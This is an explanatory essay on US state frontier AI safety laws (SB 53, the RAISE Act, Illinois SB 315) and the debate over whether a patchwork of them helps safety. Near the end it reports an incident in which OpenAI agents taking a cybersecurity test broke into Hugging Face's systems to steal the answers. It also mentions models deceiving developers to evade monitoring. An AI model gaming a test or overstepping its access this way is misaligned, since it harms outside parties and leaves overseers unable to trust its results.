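# Whether a patchwork of state frontier AI laws helps or hurts AI safety

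## What the state frontier AI laws require

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed one. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Congress has passed no such law. All three state laws have the narrow aim of lowering the chance of a catastrophe involving an AI model, and they mostly do this by requiring companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

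People who take that kind of catastrophe seriously still disagree about the laws. Some think they make AI safer. Others think a patchwork, or a set of state laws on the same subject with different requirements, uses up effort and goodwill needed for other safety work. Still others would give up the state laws in exchange for a single national standard, if it were good enough.

### Which models, which companies, which risks

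ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models, which developers train on broad data, design for general output, and can adapt to many tasks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so developers run very large numbers of chips in parallel.

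The operation count is a stand-in for danger, used because a developer knows its computing budget before training a model, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and company rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the use of computing thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

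Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and has a few duties. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's legislators explained this narrow scope in the findings that open the Act. They were concerned that the most advanced systems could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control, and they wanted early warning of these risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that this would call for more legislation.

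Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law covers a handful of companies and reports a concern that a company might avoid the thresholds by staying just under 10^26 operations or by arranging its business to keep revenue below the line. The affiliate rule makes it harder to keep revenue down this way. But because the test uses revenue rather than funding, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold little escapes most of the Act. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

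"Catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a frontier model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
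- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm that builds up gradually over many small incidents, risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

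### SB 53, duty by duty

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on suppliers of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53 follows their report. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

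A large frontier developer's main duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. This document sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten topics it must cover, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its response to incidents, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

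Each company decides what to write under each heading. The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, prescribes no test, and does not require official approval before a model's release. A company that breaks its own framework can now be fined. It may lawfully revise the framework, even to lower its standards, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

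*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends this design as a response to limited evidence about which safety measures work. Writing rules too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting too long may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives officials ways to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

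Before or when a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must summarize in the report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system cards that developers already publish with new models can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

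Developers give other information to the state in confidence. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

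The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and would exclude many alarming events. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

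The Act also covers models that developers use only internally, for example to write code or do research. Such use doesn't trigger a transparency report, because the Act counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Cal OES accepts these summaries and the incident reports through an online portal, linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators and the governor receive a yearly report that pools and anonymizes the incidents, the first due on 1 January 2027.

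Because the Act relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, it also protects employees who speak up. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company is breaking the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that unlawful retaliation contributed to a dismissal or similar action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and present the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

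The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, including when they report that the company has violated SB 53. But that law covers reports of legal violations, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal has much less protection.

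A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large frontier developer that breaks these rules, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of any such developer's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it, though employees can bring their own cases over retaliation. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the Act but do not face this penalty.

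### What New York and Illinois add

Much of the RAISE Act now matches SB 53 word for word, though it has no whistleblower section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement adopted California's $500 million revenue test and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York's additions are mostly administrative. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill with the new text, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and makes large frontier developers pay for it. These developers must file a statement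 of who owns them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can write regulations and may consider new reporting requirements, so New York can extend the law without returning to the legislature. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its main novelty as a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially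 complied with the Act's framework and transparency duties, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, but is not required to judge whether the framework is any good. Illinois otherwise combines New York's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline, ownership statement and scale of fines with California's whistleblower rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the anonymous internal reporting channel as an advance on California's law, but SB 53 already requires one, with monthly updates.

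### What is in force, and what is pending

In December 2026 only California's law is in force. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as codified, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but two of its largest duties begin a year later.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act; SB 315's ownership statements, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protection |
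| 1 January 2028 | SB 315's framework duty and yearly audit |

Under the Illinois statute, only the framework and audit requirements are delayed until 2028. For a year, Illinois will therefore require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to have a framework, so the gap should matter little in practice. Summaries of the Illinois law are confusing on the 2028 date, and one sentence in the Davis Wright Tremaine alert reads as if it also applies to transparency and incident reports.

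Similar bills are pending in other states, with little sign of movement. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), introduced in June 2025, would require large developers to adopt safety protocols and, as in Illinois, undergo outside audits. Gander Newsroom, a Michigan outlet, reported that the bill defines "critical risk" as serious harm to more than 100 people or over $100 million in damage, and that it would cover companies spending more than $100 million a year on foundation models. The *HB 4668* page on LegiList, a bill tracker, shows it still in a House committee, with the last action on 19 March 2026. In Massachusetts, S. 2630 would leave outside audits optional. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 placed it among the bills at an early stage of discussion.

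### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress could override all of these state requirements. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher wage. Federal law on medical devices is roughly a ceiling, since it stops states from adding their own safety requirements. Either kind of standard can be strict or weak, so a ceiling could require much more than any current state law, or much less. Congress can also preempt state laws without replacing them, as a ten-year moratorium it considered and dropped in 2025 would have done.

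The state laws allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois allows a similar substitution for its Act as a whole, if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as those in the Act.

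### Two comparisons

To say that these laws help or hurt safety is to compare them with something, and the answer can change with the choice.

One way to judge the state laws is to compare them with having no law. The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as California's legislators acknowledged, though they complained that the reporting was uneven. The laws add a penalty for breaking a promise, a confidential channel to the state and some protection for employees, and the question is whether these additions are worth the cost of compliance. A $1 million fine counts as a gain on this comparison, however small it is to the companies, because the alternative is no fine.

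The other comparison is with a federal statute. No such statute exists, so anyone making this comparison has to specify which one they have in mind, how likely it is to pass, and whether the state laws make it more or less likely. The same fine may look small beside a federal statute, and three state offices that receive much the same reports may look wasteful beside one national agency. State laws could easily be worse than a federal minimum standard with audits and large fines, and better than a weak federal law that preempts them.

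The governors who signed the laws hold that a federal law would be better, but that a state law is better than waiting. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes a statement in which Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". Pritzker told reporters, according to Capitol News Illinois, that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. Their position is compatible with the view that AI safety is a national problem. To disagree with them, a critic would have to argue that state laws make a good federal law harder to get, or that they do too little, even now, to justify the burdens they impose.

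## The case that state laws make AI safer

The governors defend the state laws as better than waiting for Congress. The legislators who wrote the laws, and the advocates and researchers who support them, hope for more. Some expect states to learn by trial which rules work. Some expect a rule passed in one big state to bind the whole industry in practice. Others mainly want duties in place, and a strong bargaining position, by the time Congress acts. People often make all three arguments together, but the arguments rest on different premises, some of which conflict.

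### Laboratories of democracy

The idea of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma requirement that anyone who wanted to make and sell ice first obtain a certificate from the state. Brandeis dissented without arguing that Oklahoma had found the right policy. Some businessmen thought the economy would not stabilize until new firms needed permission to enter overcrowded industries, and Brandeis wrote that "whether that view is sound nobody knows".

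Brandeis's argument for letting Oklahoma go ahead started from that ignorance. He called the economic and social sciences "largely uncharted seas", credited trial and error for progress in physical science and invention, and wanted governments to have the same freedom to experiment. He thought a federal system keeps the trials small, because a "single courageous State" can try something new "without risk to the rest of the country". The ruling against Oklahoma has not been formally overruled, but the reference article *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* notes that later decisions giving legislatures broad authority have effectively superseded it.

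Nobody knows which rules lower the risk of an AI catastrophe either, so the argument's starting point applies well to AI. The argument also requires states to try different rules, someone to track the results, and other governments to copy what worked. In July 2025 the states' proposals looked varied. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, compared three bills that all required companies to publish safety protocols but differed in what else they required. California's would require companies to publish a report on each major new model, New York's would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of mass harm, and Michigan's would have required yearly outside audits.

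CSIS researchers make the laboratory argument most fully. They call the states test beds whose exploration "can—and should—inform federal approaches". Much of their evidence, though, is about which bills passed. Strict ones such as SB 1047 failed, and lighter ones became law. Congress can usefully learn from this what legislators and companies will accept, but a rule can fail in a legislature because it is effective and expensive. New York dropped its ban on risky releases before the final text, so its law won't show whether the ban would have worked.

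The Illinois audit requirement comes closer to a real experiment. According to the law firm Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that the state had not established "the necessary infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators". The association preferred the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study independent verification before requiring it. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, answered that a market for such audits was already developing and included large accounting firms. More debate is unlikely to settle this, but if Illinois goes first, other states can see whether the auditors are competent or the audits are a formality before deciding whether to copy the requirement.

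The sponsors like to describe their laws as a chain of this kind. In September 2026 the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that New York had built on California's law and Illinois had then added required auditors. But New York's legislature passed its first version in June 2025, a month before Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53. New York borrowed from California later, when it rewrote its Act to match California's.

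The argument fails if states cannot tell a good rule from a bad one. Catastrophes are rare, so no state is likely to show that its law prevented one. It is also hard to compare companies under a rule with companies outside it, because the same dozen or so companies fall under every one of these laws. States can still compare narrower outcomes, such as whether auditors find breaches that the published documents did not reveal, whether incident reports arrive in time to be useful, and what each duty costs. These comparisons help only if the rules stay different long enough to produce results, and if later states use those results to decide which rules to copy rather than copying untested ones.

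### The California effect

A state's rule on frontier models might have effects beyond its borders, whereas Brandeis assumed that an experiment stays inside the state that runs it. Some supporters are counting on those wider effects. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors of New York's bill said in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard" in the absence of federal leadership. Phillips-Robins and Singer had found the same ambition among state legislators generally, who saw a chance to shape AI governance for their own citizens "and for everyone else".

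The model for this is vehicle emissions regulation. California began regulating emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government started a national program, as the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* recounts. In 1965, a federal health official testified to Congress that, as a carmaker, you "would go out of your mind" trying to design separate engines for Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania. By 1967, several other states were preparing to follow California. Congress then barred states from setting their own standards, with an exemption for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. A California congressman argued that the state's pioneering work offered the nation "a unique laboratory".

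Ten years later Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided they copied them exactly, and in 1990 it barred those states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle". Carmakers, who had feared 51 different standards and asked for a single one, ended up with two. Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, mostly because of the catalytic converter, and that California's early standards are a major reason new vehicles everywhere have one.

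David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named this pattern the California effect. In Ma and Woods's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* (2022), a radio report, Vogel attributes it to the size of the market and the cost of making separate products. Californians spent about one in eight American consumer dollars in 2020, so few manufacturers could afford to leave, and those that had to build a cleaner car for California might as well sell it everywhere. Companies that have already paid to comply may then want the same rule elsewhere. German carmakers, who sold many of their cars in California, pressed for European standards as close to California's as possible.

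The stricter state must also be able to act against products that fall short of its standards. California could keep cars that failed its emissions rules off its market, but SB 53 doesn't let the state do the same with AI models. The law's fines are small for a large company, so the pressure to comply comes mostly from the prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity.

A frontier model seems to fit better than a car on the other two counts. A carmaker can run two production lines, but a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and usually serves the same model to customers in every state. It writes one safety framework for the whole company and posts it online, where people in any state can read it. A second, laxer framework for the other states would save almost nothing and be embarrassing to publish. Several frontier developers also have their headquarters in California, which was never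 true of the big carmakers.

Vogel's own work complicates this argument. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, reviewed the research and found that rules about products spread much more readily than rules about how companies make them. In their example, buyers cannot tell whether steel was made in a clean furnace or a dirty one, so a mill has no reason to adopt another place's furnace rules. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, tested for a wider effect using data on what each state's pollution controls cost from 1977 to 1994. They found "at best a minor role for California", even among its immediate neighbors.

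SB 53 mostly regulates process, so on the standard account it should have little effect outside California. The best reply is that a steelmaker can run each furnace by local rules, while a developer has a single process for each model. That seems right for risk assessments and safeguards. It is less convincing for duties that a developer could confine to California, such as sending reports to a state office or protecting the employees who work there.

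Cost also affects whether stricter rules spread. Vogel and Kagan describe two European trade bans with different results. When Europe moved to ban fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada and, to a lesser degree, the United States tightened their policies, because the change was cheap. When Europe banned beef from hormone-treated cattle, the United States gave up an important export market rather than change its rules. Carmakers may also stop applying a stricter standard nationwide if the cost gets too high. *Curbing Emissions* studies a question raised by the Trump administration's 2018 plan to freeze the federal fuel-economy standard, which threatened to leave federal and California rules so far apart that carmakers would sell different models in states that followed California and states that did not.

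Light rules are therefore the most likely to spread, but they also change developers' behavior the least. The argument fails if companies can practically treat California separately, for example by delaying a release or withholding a feature there. It also fails if the law only requires what they would have done nationwide anyway. A state law has an effect beyond the state only if it leads a developer to do something elsewhere that it would not otherwise have done.

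### Holding ground

The last argument is based on Congress's inaction, so it would hold even if states learned nothing from each other and their rules had no effect outside their borders. Akerman quotes Didech's opening concession: "The states shouldn't be doing this." Didech thought a federal approach would be best, but said Congress had not taken up the issue and the technology was moving too fast to wait. Newsom took a similar position when he signed SB 53. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that he told lawmakers to watch for federal rules and said the state might have more work to do to align with them.

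A state law turns voluntary promises into legal duties. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said a central aim of SB 53 was to codify the voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made and "establish a level playing field". Competition with companies that made no such commitments may push a developer to drop its own, and SB 53 prevents it from doing so quietly.

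The laws also give state offices a new right to incident reports and risk summaries, and the staff who read them learn the subject. Congress could later draw on both the reports and the staff's expertise. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on SB 53, told The New Republic, for *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), that the law was the first time any American jurisdiction had clearly said that catastrophic risk from advanced AI "is worth taking seriously". He also argued for acting soon, because some companies want to grow and embed themselves so fast that they will be too entrenched to regulate by the time the public demands rules.

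State laws also affect the bargaining over a federal law, because they change what happens if the talks fail. A company that wants no rules can welcome failure if no state has passed any. Once several states have laws, failure leaves companies subject to all of them, so those that dislike a patchwork have a reason to support a federal standard, and advocates of regulation have something to trade. Didech expected this effect, saying that the laws "create a world where it's more likely for the federal government to pass something". Schweikert, reporting for Capitol News Illinois, found that Illinois legislators more widely also hoped to further a national standard.

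The car precedent supports this better than it supports the purely market-based explanation. According to the National Academies, Congress based the 1965 national emissions standards mainly on testimony that divergent state rules would cause trouble. When Congress preempted the states two years later, it let California, which had already acted, keep its power to set its own rules. But the federal law came eight years after California's first rules, and frontier AI changes far more in eight years than car engines did.

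State laws can also set the starting point for negotiations over a federal law. Illinois will accept a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires audits, so it has in effect told Congress what it wants. Akerman notes that a developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would still be violating Illinois law, so the state's attorney general might be able to enforce a federal standard that federal officials had chosen to ignore. Wiener told The New Republic that preemption usually comes with "a comprehensive regulatory scheme", and that the two sides could then fight over what the scheme should be.

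The sponsors do not think state laws alone are enough. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Wiener, Bores and Didech asked the leading developers to negotiate an independently verified safety pact among themselves. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They added that the pact should not replace state or federal law.

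This argument fails if the duties are too weak to matter or nobody uses the reports. It also fails if the laws make the federal outcome worse. Companies that want relief from a patchwork may find it easier to get Congress to preempt state laws without replacing them than to negotiate a good federal standard. Congress might instead model a federal law on the modest state laws and make it a ceiling, so that no state could require more.

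## The case that state laws set safety back

Critics of the state laws use similar language, especially the word "patchwork", but some of them want opposite things. One group wants American companies to build faster, with as few rules as possible. Another wants serious safety rules but thinks state legislatures should not write them. Asking whether critics would support a federal law at least as demanding as SB 53 helps tell these groups apart.

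### The race with China

In an executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of fifty sets of state rules, which he said burden companies, especially start-ups. He described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and complained that some states force ideological bias into models and that some regulate beyond their borders.

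Business groups make much the same case. The president of TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the order and said that more than 1,000 state bills in one year threatened America's ability to compete. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, citing national security as well as the economy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Who Regulates AI* that states should police harmful uses of AI and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

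Losing a commercial race is not a catastrophe as these laws define it. The China argument becomes a safety argument only if state rules slow American developers noticeably, the delay helps Chinese developers overtake them, and a Chinese lead makes a catastrophe more likely. The last step is plausible because a country that is well ahead can hold back a dangerous model without losing its lead, and it has more influence over international rules. But a lead helps safety only if the leader gives up some of it to be more cautious. Trump cites the race as a reason to give up as little as possible, and the order does not address catastrophic risk.

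Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, calls the race with China a handy argument, which companies also hope will win them bailouts and energy subsidies. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, warned that a few large states would hobble the national effort. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* pointed out in reply that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and caught up anyway. This suggests that regulation need not hold a country back, although Chinese companies might have moved even faster without it. Lax rules can also lose a country customers. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), safety failures could undermine the credibility of American AI while other countries are adopting the technology.

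State frontier laws help China only if they delay American models, so the key evidence is how many weeks of delay, if any, they have caused. The revenue threshold also exempts the start-ups that Trump worried about from most of the duties.

### Safety rules, but from Washington

Other critics take catastrophic risk seriously but object to states regulating it. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* while SB 1047, California's stricter earlier bill, was pending. They were more optimistic about the risk than the bill's supporters, but did not necessarily oppose such rules at the federal level. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, is more worried about the danger. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he argued that AI has made bioweapons easier to build and defenses have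 not kept pace, so frontier models should be a matter for the national government alone.

Two of Silicon Valley's representatives in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also prefer federal rules. In August 2024, they and six other California Democrats wrote to Governor Newsom opposing SB 1047. Roll Call's *Members of Congress Pushed Back on California’s AI Bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws from preemption. They thought AI was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries.

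Their letter is weaker evidence against the laws that eventually passed, because they praised SB 1047's public reporting and whistleblower provisions, and SB 53 kept similar ones. Lofgren also does not side with the White House. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), she called Trump's order unlawful and asked for a bipartisan federal standard.

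In September 2026, both told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Two years after the veto, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the site that California could have spent that time setting up mandatory audits.

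The fullest answer to these critics is *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib accepts many of their criticisms but thinks most would apply to any law, since every statute has vague terms and every regulator is short of staff. He argues that rejecting a state bill in favor of a federal one makes sense only for someone who can describe a better law and has reason to expect Congress to offer it.

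### Duplicate paperwork

Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and a developer needs the same people to design its safeguards. If every state requires its own documents, reports and audits, these experts will spend more time describing safety work and less time doing it. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argues more broadly that conflicting state requirements slow innovation without making the public safer (Lehane, 2026).

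The three frontier laws conflict less than this suggests. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach under the name "reverse federalism". Even Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, concedes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a common template may suit the largest developers, but it worries about the smaller companies that build on their models.

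Salib argued in June 2025 that a first state law could not create a patchwork, and that later states would probably copy it. With three laws passed, the first point no longer applies, but the second has held up fairly well. The useful measure would be the extra hours that safety researchers, rather than lawyers, spend on the second and third states' laws. Illinois's yearly audit should be counted separately because it adds new work rather than duplicating existing work, and its value depends on what the auditors find.

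### Missing secrets and missing staff

An evaluator can't tell whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon without knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that information secret. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that state legislators without classified intelligence could weigh safety against the drawbacks of slowing a strategic industry. They also asked how California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, would recruit the experts to oversee that industry. Lehane points to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this work and can test advanced systems before developers deploy them widely.

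This objection was stronger against SB 1047, which would have created a new state body to oversee frontier models. SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, so state officials have less to judge. Akerman observes that Illinois relies on the expertise of private auditors rather than its own. TechNet responds that the auditors will have to make "highly subjective determinations", as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Federal testing can also continue alongside all three laws. SB 53's main duties apply before anything goes wrong, so Lehane's further claim that states acting alone often have to rely on liability after the harm does not describe it.

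The value of these laws depends on whether a state office can spot a serious flaw in the documents a company publishes or sends it, and the early signs are not encouraging. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Rules from someone else's legislature

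Ball and Rozenshtein's most fundamental objection is about democracy. Because most of the leading laboratories are in California, the state could decide how much risk everyone accepts, even though its view may differ from the country's.

Frazier argues that because developers cannot afford a separate training run for each state, one state's training rules shape the model that people everywhere get. People outside that state did not elect the legislators who wrote the rules, and they cannot escape the rules by moving. Frazier contrasts this with California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised under certain conditions, which the Supreme Court let stand. Farmers did not have to change their whole production process for California, and "a pig is a pig" either way, but a model trained to meet one state's requirements is a different product.

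Supporters who hope for a de facto national standard see the reach of state laws as a success. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the nation's people but 40 percent of its AI market.

The objection is about legitimacy rather than safety, since an illegitimate rule can still make people safer. It bears on safety if one state's legislators misjudge the risk, or if the rule doesn't last because the rest of the country resents it.

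People in other states do have a remedy, because they help elect Congress, which can override California. Ball and Rozenshtein suggest that Congress may have deliberately chosen not to act, since a bipartisan group of senators gave the regulation of models low priority after the Senate's 2023 forums on AI. But if inaction counts as a decision, Congress has also decided to let states act. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 bill, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. Inaction by California would also affect people elsewhere, since a pandemic that began with a model built in San Francisco would spread beyond the state.

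Frazier's argument depends on state laws changing the models themselves. SB 53 sets no training requirements. If it changes only what companies publish, a Texan gets the same model and can also read the company's safety framework, so it is hard to argue that the law imposes much on them. The objection has more force if companies retrain or withhold models because of the law.

### False assurance

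Some critics believe that California governs AI for the whole country, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its law does nothing. The complaint that the law is too weak comes mostly from other critics, who fear it will persuade the public and Congress that the problem has been dealt with.

Newsom used a version of this argument to veto SB 1047. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

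Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. It argues that such a law would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". It also notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. That example shows that disclosure can be inadequate, but showing that it does harm would require evidence that regulators or investors relaxed because of it.

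*Against AI Half Measures* argues that lawmakers who go straight to half-hearted guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) likewise argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none because it legitimizes what the industry already does. But that argument was about a federal law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from going further. It counts more heavily against such a law than against California's SB 53, because California and other states can still add to a weak state law.

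The break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, in the summer of 2026 was a partial test of the idea that state laws make people complacent. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack to steal the answers. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Critics had predicted this kind of gap, but it did not make people complacent. Legislators held a hearing, the attorney general announced an investigation, and OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. However, Newsom's office answered criticism by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, which is closer to the complacency critics fear.

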